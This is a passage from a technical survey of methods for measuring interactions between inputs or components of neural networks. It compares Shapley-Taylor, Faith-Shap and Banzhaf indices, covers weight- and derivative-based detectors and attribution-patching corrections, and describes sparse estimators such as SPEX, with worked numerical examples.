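*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) replaces the recursive axiom with efficiency, which requires the scores of all scored sets to add up to the whole output. The user first chooses an order k, the size of the largest sets that get a score. With ten components and k = 2, there are 10 scores for single components and 45 for pairs.

Efficiency raises the question of where to put interactions of order three and above. Their interaction distribution axiom settles it: a pure interaction among the members of T must contribute nothing to any smaller set below size k. In an order-two explanation, the 8 that needs a, b and c cannot go to the single components. It has to go to the pairs, and by symmetry each pair gets a third of it. The general formula is:

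Shapley-Taylor index of S, if s < k: m(S)

Shapley-Taylor index of S, if s = k: sum over all sets T containing S of m(T) / (number of subsets of T of size k)

The pairs ab, ac and bc therefore score 6.67, 2.67 and 2.67, and the single components score 2, 0 and 0. The name comes from the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder that covers everything else. Here that point is the fully ablated model, and the top-order scores are the remainder.

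The Shapley-Taylor index gives ab a score of 6.67, while the Shapley interaction index gives it 8, because they weight the presence of component c differently. Both average the second difference of a and b, which is 4 without c and 12 with c, over random orders of restoring the components. For Shapley-Taylor, c counts as present only if it is restored before both a and b. This happens in a third of the orders, so the average is 4 × 2/3 + 12 × 1/3 = 6.67. For the Shapley interaction index, we first fuse a and b into one player, so c comes before it in half the orders and the average is 8.

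### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, objected that Shapley-Taylor's lower-order scores ignore all but the smallest coalitions. They started from a different property of the Shapley value, which is that its scores give the best additive approximation to v under a particular weighting of the coalitions. Faith-Shap extends that approximation to interactions. At order two, it chooses single and pair scores so that, for every coalition S,

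v(S) ≈ v(∅) + the scores of all single components and pairs inside S

Faith-Shap scores minimise the weighted sum of squared errors over coalitions, subject to an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions. With n components, a coalition of size s has a weight proportional to 1 / (C × s × (n − s)), where C is the number of coalitions of that size, so nearly empty and nearly full coalitions get the most weight. With 11 components, a coalition of one has 126 times the weight of a coalition of five. Tsai and colleagues proved that among all indices defined by such a regression, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency over all scored sets.

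At order two, their general formula simplifies to:

Faith-Shap score of a pair S = sum over all sets T containing S of 6 × m(T) / (t(t + 1))

Faith-Shap score of a single i = m(i) − sum over all sets T containing i, with t at least 3, of 2(t − 2) × m(T) / (t(t + 1))

In the running example, each pair gets half of the three-way coefficient, and each single component loses a sixth of that coefficient so that the total stays at 14. The table compares all four indices, with Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap computed at order two.

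| Set | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 6.67 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| b | 0 | 4.67 | 4 | 0 | −1.33 |
| c | 0 | 2.67 | 2 | 0 | −1.33 |
| a, b | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.67 | 8 |
| a, c | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 4 |
| b, c | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 4 |
| a, b, c | 8 | 8 | 8 | none | none |
| Total | 14 | 38 | 36 | 14 | 14 |

To see what the regression achieves, we can add up the order-two scores inside each coalition and compare the result with the true output.

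| Intact components | v | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |
| c | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |
| a, b | 6 | 8.67 | 7.33 |
| a, c | 2 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| b, c | 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| a, b, c | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for single components but overestimates every pair by 2.67. Faith-Shap is off by 1.33 on each of the six intermediate coalitions, and its total squared error is half as large.

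A drawback of Faith-Shap is that its single scores are hard to interpret on their own. Components b and c score −1.33, although adding either one never lowers a coalition's output. Their negative scores offset pair scores that are too high in small coalitions. Dhamdhere and colleagues had already complained about misleading signs of this kind. They considered repairing the Shapley interaction index by subtracting half of each pair score from the Shapley value of each member of the pair. In the running example, this repair gives exactly the Faith-Shap scores.

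A variant called Faith-Banzhaf weights all coalitions equally and doesn't require an exact fit at the empty and full coalitions. Its top-order scores equal the Banzhaf interaction index, so Banzhaf pair scores are also coefficients in a best-fitting approximation. In the running example, that approximation is the functional ANOVA of v without the three-way term. It is off by 1 for every coalition and reproduces 20/21 of the variance of v.

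### How much each index depends on small coalitions

The indices differ more when interactions involve more components. This table gives the share of a pure interaction's coefficient that each index assigns to each pair of components in the interaction.

| Order of the interaction | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor (order two) | Faith-Shap (order two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
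| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 1/45 | 3/55 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues call the Shapley interaction scores inflated because the scores for the 45 pairs in a ten-way interaction worth 1 add up to 5. The Shapley-Taylor scores for the same pairs add up to 1.

The choice of index can also change the sign of a score. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction, so one might expect a pair score of about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.113, but the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and order-two Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1.

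The second difference of two people is −0.1 whenever at least two others are present. It is +1.9 when nobody else is present, because neither could have done the task alone. Shapley-Taylor gives the case with nobody else present 18 percent of the weight, compared with 10 percent for the Shapley interaction index, 4.5 percent for Faith-Shap and 0.2 percent for Banzhaf. Shapley-Taylor also gives every individual a score of 0, which is correct for someone working alone but a poor description of what a person adds to a team of ten.

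A model with almost every component under study ablated may be a poor guide to how those components work in the intact model. This is a reason to prefer Faith-Shap or Banzhaf for model internals, unless the aim is to find small sets of components that are sufficient for a behaviour.

### Two choices that fix a method

Fumagalli and colleagues showed in 2025 that, once the analyst has decided what v measures, two choices account for most of the differences between explanation methods of this kind. One is whether to replace absent features with fixed baseline values, draws from their overall distribution, or draws from their distribution given the features that are present. For network components, zero and mean ablation correspond to a fixed baseline, and resample ablation corresponds to drawing from the overall distribution.

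The other choice is how much of the higher-order interactions to include. A pure interaction score includes none of them and equals the Möbius coefficient. A full score includes all of them and equals the second difference with every other component intact. A partial score includes a share of them, as all four indices above do. In the running example, the pure scores for ab, ac and bc are 4, 0 and 0, and the full scores are 12, 8 and 8. Every partial score in the earlier table lies between these limits. Pure and full scores also take much less computation, because each pair's score needs only four coalitions, whereas an exact partial score needs all 2^n.

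Their test on a language model trained to judge film reviews shows how much the second choice matters. In the review "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", "but" had a negative pure effect because on its own it made the review look slightly worse. Its partial and full effects were positive, and it had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". The model had apparently learned that "but" can reverse an earlier judgement.

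In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score single features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that how absent features are handled is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Interaction scores have the same problem, and they also depend on the index and its order.

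### Pairs of words and sounds

Researchers have mostly applied these indices to the inputs of language models, where a reader can check the scores against the meaning of a sentence. Tsai and colleagues applied order-two Faith-Shap to BERT, a 2018 language model, which they used to classify film reviews. "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818, since "never forgot this movie" is praise. "Only" and "good" each had a positive score, but their interaction was −0.375. In "appalling waste of space", two words had an interaction of +0.357, probably because either was enough to make the review negative. This redundancy has a positive sign because the effect that the words duplicate is negative.

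*Using Shapley Interactions to Understand How Models Use Structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared pairwise Shapley-Taylor scores with known linguistic structure. In text models that predict the next word, the interaction between two tokens was related to how close they were in the syntax of the sentence. These models, and models that fill in masked words, also had nonlinear interactions within idioms, whose meaning does not follow from the separate words. In speech models, stretches of sound interacted more where a neighbouring consonant tends to change how people pronounce a vowel. The scores describe interactions between inputs and do not identify the components of the model that produce them.

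### Can one signed number per pair be enough?

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single signed number cannot separate unique contributions (available whatever else is present), redundant contributions (also available from other components) and synergistic contributions (available only in combination).

Their theorem concerns a model that computes the XOR of three random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any one bit with a random draw makes the average output 1/2, whatever the other two are. The value function is therefore 1/2 for every coalition except the full one. Apart from the constant, the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is the triple's, which is ±1/2 depending on the input. According to the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap erase this interaction by giving every pair a score of zero,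 while the Shapley interaction index misrepresents it as a pair effect by giving each pair ±1/4.

Whether the scores are zero depends on the order of the index, and the theorem does not specify that order for Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap. This is easy to check with a game whose value is 1 only when all three players are present, because the XOR model is that game multiplied by ±1/2, plus a constant.

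| Index | Pair score, all-or-nothing game | Pair score, XOR model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | ±1/4 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | ±1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 1/3 | ±1/6 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 1/2 | ±1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, order three | 0 | 0 |

The proof assumes that the pair scores of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap depend only on coefficients of order two and below. This is true of the order-three versions, but they also score the triple and correctly assign the whole interaction to it, so the interaction is missed only if the analyst discards that score. In the order-two versions, the pair scores are not zero.

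In the accompanying experiment, Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on the three-way XOR and reported that their own measures recovered 320 to 412 times as much signal as the pair indices. But if the pair scores are 1/4 in size, as the theorem gives for the Shapley interaction index, the ratio should be about 2. Positive and negative pair scores probably cancelled when averaged over inputs. The paper's own measures use the model's loss (its prediction error), which falls by the same amount on every input when the third bit becomes available. The Shapley interaction index would also give +1/4 on every input if applied to the reduction in loss. Much of the reported advantage may therefore come from measuring loss instead of output.

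A majority vote among three components outputs 1 if at least two are intact. When the third component is ablated, the other two form an AND gate with a second difference of +1. When it is intact, they form an OR gate with a second difference of −1. The Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf index and order-two Faith-Shap average these to 0, the same score as for two components that never interact. Order-two Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 because it gives the ablated case twice as much weight. Dhamdhere and colleagues used majority votes to criticise the Shapley interaction index, but any single average combines the synergy and the redundancy into one number.

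### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each component, based on its gain, which is the improvement it makes when added to a coalition. They compute the gain for every coalition of the other components and keep three values: the smallest gain, the largest gain, and the gain when no other component is present. Then:

unique U = smallest gain

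redundant R = gain alone − smallest gain

synergistic S = largest gain − gain alone

The three numbers add up to the largest gain. Gains are defined as reductions in loss, but the method works for any value function in which higher is better. The table shows the method applied to the logic gates from earlier and to the majority vote.

| Rule | U | R | S | Shapley value | Shapley interaction of a pair |
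|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| XOR | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The negative U for XOR means that each component does harm when the other is present. U's sign therefore distinguishes interference from duplication, which the sign of a pair score cannot do. The three numbers do not detect the redundancy in the majority vote, because R compares a component's smallest gain with its gain alone, and a single voter's gain alone is zero.

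For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues also use the largest positive second difference over all coalitions of the other components and the absolute value of the most negative one. Both are 1 in the majority vote, which shows that each pair is synergistic for one coalition and redundant for another.

Using extremes instead of averages lets one unusual coalition determine a score, however rarely the model is in a similar state. Exact values also require evaluating all 2^n coalitions. An experimenter who samples only some of them may miss the smallest gain and therefore overestimate U.

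Aghilar and colleagues also tested whether the method recovers known structure, using artificial data with eight inputs: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triple and one input with a unique effect. Over five training runs, the estimates correlated strongly with the true roles for unique effects (0.98) and for synergy between pairs (0.91). For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.19 for single inputs and 0.26 for pairs. A trained network may use only one of two redundant inputs, in which case the model contains no redundancy. Either way, the experiment supports the method's synergy scores much better than its redundancy scores, including the redundancy scores they report for ten attention heads in GPT-2 small.

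## Detecting interactions from weights and derivatives

Computing an exact Shapley or Banzhaf index requires the output of every coalition, which is impractical for more than about twenty components. With access to the model, we can instead detect interactions from its weights or derivatives. This takes much less computation, but these methods make assumptions about where interactions form or how smoothly the output changes.

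### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) introduced Neural Interaction Detection in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. The method ranks interactions between the inputs of a plain feedforward network by inspecting the network's weights. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The final output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.

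A sum creates no interactions, so interactions have to form at the nonlinear units. Tsang and colleagues proved that a set of inputs can interact only if some hidden unit depends on all of them. They score only the units in the first hidden layer to keep the search small.

A set's score at one unit is the unit's influence on the output times the smallest absolute weight with which any input in the set enters the unit. To find the influence, we take the absolute value of every weight above the first layer and multiply the weight matrices together. This adds up, over all paths from the unit to the output, the product of the absolute weights along each path. The result is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's value. Summing over units gives the total:

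strength of S = sum over first-layer units of (influence × smallest absolute incoming weight from S)

Suppose x and y enter one hidden unit with weights 3 and 2, and a second unit with weights 0.5 and 4. The units have influences of 1 and 2, respectively. The first unit contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the second contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the interaction strength is 3.

The minimum is a sensible choice because an input with zero weight can't interact at that unit, however large the other weights are. Tsang and colleagues also fitted a quadratic function to a single ReLU unit with two inputs, x and y, between −1 and 1. The coefficient of xy was always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight.

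For larger sets, the method uses a greedy ranking. At each unit it sorts the inputs by absolute weight and scores only the top two, the top three, and so on. With p inputs, each unit yields p − 1 candidate sets instead of about 2^p. The method then ranks the sets by their total strength over the units where they were candidates. To choose a cutoff, Tsang and colleagues fitted a simpler model with single-variable effects and the top-ranked interactions, adding interactions until its error on held-out data stopped falling.

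The original tests, now mainly of historical interest, used ten artificial functions of ten variables. The method ranked a true interacting pair above a non-interacting one 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on decision trees, and 76 percent for Friedman's H-statistic. Part of the gap with the H-statistic may come from the underlying models, since the H-statistic was computed from a rule ensemble and not the neural network. The greedy ranking also often reported three linked pairs, as in xy + xz + yz, as a single three-way interaction.

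The strength is never negative, so it cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) pointed out in *Explaining Explanations* that the strength also depends on how the network computes its function. For example, ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) equals x + y, which has no interaction, but the method gives it a strength of 2. A network that handles x and y in separate units can compute the same sum and score 0. Tsang and colleagues recognised that interactions can cancel in this way, but thought exact cancellation unlikely in a trained network.

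Considering only the first layer can cause the opposite error. If one first-layer unit copies x, another copies y, and a second-layer unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1), the network is an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1. No first-layer unit receives both inputs, so the computed interaction strength between x and y is 0.

### Why it does not transfer to transformers

In a feedforward network, fixed weights determine how strongly one unit can affect the next, so a product of absolute weights limits a unit's influence on the output. This limit doesn't hold for attention, because attention scores multiply two activation vectors. The effect of changing one vector depends on the other, which varies by prompt and isn't in any weight matrix. Many newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, also multiply activations inside their MLP layers.

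Residual connections cause a second problem because the residual stream carries each component's output past every later layer. Two components can therefore first interact at any layer downstream, and no single layer is enough to find all their interactions. Tsang and colleagues also trained their networks with a penalty on large weights to suppress unimportant paths, which someone studying an existing language model cannot do without changing the model.

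Part of the calculation could still work inside one ordinary MLP layer. An SAE feature adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, so its incoming weight at a neuron is the dot product of that direction with the neuron's weights. The minimum rule then gives a score for any two features at that neuron. But these scores cover only interactions that form in that layer, and estimating the neuron's influence on the output would again require going through the later attention layers.

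### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which works on any model because it computes second differences from the model's outputs and doesn't use the weights. If each of n variables can take either its actual value or a neutral baseline, such as a blank token, then a pair has 2^(n−2) second differences, one for each setting of the other variables. Archipelago averages the squares of only two of these, one with all the other variables at their actual values and one with all of them at the baseline.

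For components, these are the pair's full score (everything else intact) and pure score (everything else ablated). In the running example, v = 2a + 4ab + 8abc, the pair a and b has a full score of 12 and a pure score of 4, so its Archipelago score is (144 + 16)/2 = 80. The other two pairs each score 32.

Squaring prevents synergy and redundancy from cancelling, so each pair in the majority vote scores 1, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives it 0. But it also removes the sign, and Aghilar and colleagues list Archipelago among the methods that do not separate synergy from redundancy.

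The number of runs grows with the number of pairs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each state requires one run with no further change, 144 runs that change one head and 10,296 that change two. Both states together require 20,882 runs. To find larger sets, Archipelago merges strongly interacting pairs that share a member. It then scores each merged set S by v(S) − v(∅), the change in output when only that set has its actual values. This score measures the set's whole effect, including the separate effects of its members.

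Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago on four artificial functions of 40 variables. On all four, it ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting one. Neural Interaction Detection, two-way ANOVA and two Shapley indices were close to chance on three of the functions, which contained 20-input AND gates or more unusual variants of them. Two inputs to such an AND gate interact only when the other 18 are all present. If each input is included with probability one half, that happens in one of every 262,144 coalitions on average. They chose the functions to suit the two states that Archipelago examines, so the test shows what averaging over random coalitions can miss but provides little evidence about ordinary models.

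Archipelago assumes that large interactions do not require mixing actual and baseline values. This is plausible for words, because a blank token has no meaning that could combine with the remaining words. It is less plausible for components, because some change their behaviour when others are ablated, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. Suppose a, b and c work together only when d is ablated, so that v = abc(1 − d). The second difference of a and b is 0 with c and d both intact and 0 with both ablated, so Archipelago gives the pair a score of 0. It would still detect that each of a, b and c interacts with d.

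### Integrated Hessians

For small changes in two variables, the second difference is also approximately the mixed second derivative times the product of the two changes. The mixed second derivative measures how the slope in one variable depends on the other. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives.

The derivative at a single point can be misleading if the function levels off there. Janizek and colleagues therefore extended Integrated Gradients, an earlier method for scoring single inputs. Integrated Gradients moves all inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, averages each input's derivative along the line, and multiplies it by that input's change. The scores add up to the total change in output. Each score is itself a function of the inputs, so Janizek and colleagues applied the method a second time to find how much input j contributes to the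 score of input i:

score(ij) = (change in i) × (change in j) × ∫∫ αβ × f(ij) dα dβ

Here f(ij) is the mixed second derivative, evaluated at a fraction αβ of the way along the line, and α and β both run from 0 to 1. The method, called Integrated Hessians, also scores each input's own effect. All the scores add up to the total change in output.

When both inputs of an XOR gate go from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each input a score of 0. Integrated Hessians gives the pair a negative score, balanced by positive scores for the two inputs separately. Janizek and colleagues also tested Integrated Hessians on a transformer that correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as a positive review, and found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad".

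ReLU is a problem for any method based on second derivatives. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined. A ReLU network can therefore contain strong interactions and still have a zero Hessian at every point a program is likely to sample. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU after training with SoftPlus, the smooth function log(1 + exp(βx))/β. A larger β makes SoftPlus follow ReLU more closely but bend more sharply, so the integral needs more sample points, though in practice they needed fewer than 300. Most transformers already use smooth functions in their MLP layers, but many SAE encoders use ReLU or a similar function.

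Integrated Hessians also depends on how the function behaves between the "ablated" and "intact" states. Both ab and ReLU(a + b − 1) act as AND gates when a and b are 0 or 1, with a second difference of 1. Integrated Hessians gives the pair a total of 0.5 for the first function and about 0.35 for the second (as SoftPlus approaches ReLU), and assigns the rest to the single inputs, so its pair scores don't estimate the second difference. Sarpong and Commey count the choice of path as a general source of disagreement between attribution methods.

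Researchers still use second derivatives to find interactions. For example, *H-Sets* (2026) uses them to find groups of interacting features in image classifiers and compares its method with Archipelago and others.

### Attribution patching

Derivatives became common in work on model internals for a simpler purpose, estimating the effects of single components. Exact activation patching requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the computation that finds the derivative of the output with respect to every activation at once. If patching changes a component's activation by δ, the estimate is

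first-order estimate = gradient · δ

This treats the output as a linear function of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error by adding the next term of the Taylor series:

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the component's activation, and δᵀHδ measures how much the output curves in the direction of the patch. Calculating all of H would take a lot of compute, but the correction requires only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. A program can calculate Hδ by taking the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiating the result. Calculating both the gradient and Hδ takes about three times as much compute as attribution patching.

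Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the Hessian term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

When the patch is large, the remainder also matters. The multi-step correction divides the patch into K equal steps, computes a new gradient and Hessian term at the start of each step, and adds up the results. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

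If an activation a changes from 0 to 1 and the output is 3a + a² + a³, the true effect is 5. The first-order estimate is 3, an error of 2. The Hessian term adds 1, which reduces the error to 1, and the reliability score is 1/3. Using two steps of size 0.5, each with its own Hessian term, gives 4.75 and reduces the error to 0.25.

### Where the error comes from

Earlier attempts to improve attribution patching focused on nonlinearity at or near the patched component, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang compared this local curvature with the curvature of the whole network's output. Across three model families, the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and their correlation was only 0.04. Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. The error in attribution patching therefore comes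 mostly from how later layers respond to a patch.

The table gives average errors, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Model and task | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
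|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The procedure's best result on Llama-3.1-8B was an 82 percent reduction in error, on IOI. On factual recall, it removed less than a tenth of the error. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for a quadratic approximation.

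Curvature may not explain all the remaining error. Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time, should converge to the exact patching effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M IOI its error was 17.3 percent with 10 points and 18.5 percent with 35. This suggests another cause, such as a mismatch between how the estimates and the exact effects were computed.

Zhang and Wang also report that Integrated Hessians corrects too little, because it gives the Hessian term a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2. This is true only when the method's second-derivative part is added to the ordinary first-order estimate. The full method also averages the gradient along the path, which adds the missing 1/4 for a quadratic function, so the comparison does not fairly test Integrated Hessians as originally defined.

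The corrected scores also improved the ranking of heads. On GPT-2 IOI, they recovered all 20 heads with the largest exact effects, while attribution patching recovered 19. One head in layer 4, which detects repeated names, had a true effect of 0.77 but a first-order estimate of 0.17. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and moved the head from 27th place to 12th (its true rank was 7th). The head's reliability score was 1.32, which clearly signaled an unreliable estimate.

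The score is less precise as a general detector of bad estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score already contains the Hessian term needed for the one-step correction, so once it has been computed, correcting only the flagged components, as Zhang and Wang suggest, saves no computation. The score is more useful for deciding which components should get a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

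### Cross terms between components

The correction for component i uses only that component's own curvature, δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ. The interaction between components i and j appears in a cross term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which approximates the second difference of the two patches. Zhang and Wang omit the cross terms because ranking components by their separate effects does not require them, and say that measuring them would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products.

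In fact, n products are enough. We compute one product along the change in component i alone, with the changes in all other components set to zero. For each component j, the result has a part Hⱼᵢδᵢ, whose dot product with δⱼ is the cross term of i and j. One product therefore gives the cross terms of i with every other component, and n products, one per component, give all the pairs.

Suppose a, b and c in the running example can take any value between 0 and 1. When all three equal 1, the mixed second derivatives are 12 for a and b, 8 for a and c, and 8 for b and c. One Hessian-vector product along a gives (0, 12, 8), which contains a's interactions with both b and c.

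Computing the interactions between all 523,776 pairs of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 1,024 products per prompt. Zhang and Wang calculate that Integrated Gradients with ten points per head would take 10,240 backward passes. When one head comes before another, the calculation needs a variable for each head that controls the blend of its current output and the replacement. Without these variables, it would miss that patching the later head blocks any effect the earlier head has through it.

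Zhang and Wang's results may also include these cross terms. In their appendix, they describe computing a single product along the joint change of all components and then reading off each component's part. They say this shortcut made the method feasible for models of 8 billion parameters. But component i's part of a joint product includes its cross terms with every other component. In the running example, ablating a alone changes the output by −14, which the first-order estimate already gives exactly. The joint product would add (12 + 8)/2 = 10 and change the estimate to −4. If Zhang and Wang used this shortcut on Llama-3.1-8B, the small errors on IOI imply that the cross terms there were small or mostly cancelled.

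A table of cross terms would take little compute and could serve as a first screen for interacting pairs, but it describes the model only near the point where we compute the derivatives. For example, in an OR gate of the form min(a + b, 1) with both components intact, a small change to either leaves the output at 1. The gradient and the Hessian are therefore both zero, although the second difference is −1. Derivatives at the intact model cannot detect full redundancy of this kind. Finding it requires larger changes, such as multi-step corrections along a joint path or actual ablations of both components.

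## Estimating interactions among hundreds of components

Ablating components together measures their interaction directly, including the full redundancy that derivatives miss. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Butler and colleagues report that one ablation of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 1.7 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor, including the time to score the ablated model on 120 exam questions. At that speed, ablating every set of a given size among its 1,024 attention heads once would take:

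| Heads ablated together | Number of sets | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 523,776 | 10 days |
| 3 | 178 million | 9.6 years |
| 4 | 45.5 billion | 2,450 years |

These runs also give each pair of heads only a single second difference, measured with every other head intact. An exact Shapley or Banzhaf index requires running the model on every coalition of heads, which would take three weeks for 20 heads and 58 years for 30. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) made the exact calculation of Faith-Shap up to 280 times faster, but it sped up only the arithmetic after the model runs. The method still needs the model's output for every coalition, and its largest test had 20 players.

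### Estimators that score every interaction

The usual workaround is to sample coalitions. Permutation sampling restores the components in a random order, as in the definition of the Shapley value. When i and j are adjacent in the order, one extra run with j restored before i gives the last value needed to compute their second difference. An order of n components has n − 1 adjacent pairs and takes 2n runs in total, including the extra runs. For 1,024 heads, getting an average of one second difference per pair takes about a million runs, and one sample is a poor estimate of an average over backgrounds.

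SHAP-IQ gets more out of each run by using every sampled coalition in the estimate of every interaction. For the Banzhaf index of a pair, with coalitions drawn by fair coin tosses, the estimate is

4 × average of (± v(T))

Each sampled v(T) gets a plus sign if coalition T contains both members of the pair or neither, and a minus sign if it contains only one. The noise in the estimate depends on the size of v, however small the interaction is. If v is an accuracy of about 0.6 and we sample 5,000 coalitions, the standard error is about 0.034, so an interaction worth one percentage point of accuracy would be too small to distinguish from noise.

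*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this noise for the Shapley interaction index. With n components and m sampled coalitions of evenly distributed sizes, the bound on the variance is proportional to log(n)/m for single components and to n^(k−1)/m for interactions of order k. For the same m, going from 30 components to 1,024 therefore multiplies the bound for triples by more than 1,000.

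SVARM-IQ reduces the noise by grouping the sampled coalitions by size and by which members of the interaction they contain, then averaging each group separately. KernelSHAP-IQ fits all the scores at once by weighted regression. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but slow. The regression needs at least as many coalitions as it has unknowns, which is more than half a million for all single heads and pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

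These estimators keep a separate score for every possible interaction up to the chosen order. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, ran regressions of this kind on film reviews and could fit pair scores only for reviews of up to 63 words, third-order scores for up to 31 words, and fourth-order scores for up to 15. To handle longer inputs or higher orders, a method has to find the important interactions without listing the rest, which is possible only if most interactions are close to zero.

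### SPEX

SPEX assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients of v are large and that these belong to small sets. It chooses its masks (the patterns of what to keep and what to remove) so that it can separate the large coefficients from one another.

Suppose four components a, b, c and d have signs x, y, z and w (+1 for intact, −1 for ablated), and v = 5 + 3xz, which the experimenter does not know. The experimenter always switches a and b together, and c and d together, which leaves only four masks. In these masks x = y and z = w, so the products xz, xw, yz and yw are always equal, and the experimenter can measure only the sum of their coefficients. SPEX groups all possible sets of components into bins in this way, with one sum per bin. Here the four runs give a constant of 5, a sum of 3 for the bin that contains ac, ad, bc and bd, and zero for the other bins.

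To find out which set produced the 3, the experimenter repeats the four masks with component *a*'s state reversed in each. The total becomes −3, so the set contains *a*. Reversing *c* also changes the sign, but reversing *b* or *d* does not, so the set is *ac*.

This saves little with four components. For larger problems, Kang and colleagues generate 256 masks from eight random bits, which sorts all possible sets into 256 bins. They do this three times with different random choices. They also reverse groups of features rather than single features, choosing the groups with a BCH code, an error-correcting code designed to recover damaged messages. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set even if small coefficients in the same bin corrupt some of the signs. When the program identifies a large coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other two sets of bins. This may leave another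 large coefficient alone in its bin, so the program repeats the search.

For 93 to 215 features, this takes the original masks plus 40 group reversals, or 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. The number grows slowly with more features, reaching 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. At 1.7 seconds per run, covering all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 20 hours. Using 64 bins instead of 256 reduces the 31,488 runs to 7,872. Butler and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 runs for 100 features and interactions of order five, compared with 79 million sets of five or fewer features.

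SPEX's accuracy depends on sparsity, and Kang and colleagues say the method can fail without it. Their results on film reviews, using a small language model trained to judge sentiment, show how well the sparsity assumption holds as the input gets longer. The surrogate fit is the share of variation in the model's output that the recovered coefficients predict on new random masks. LIME is a standard method that scores each word separately.

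| Words in review | Coefficients found | SPEX fit | LIME fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
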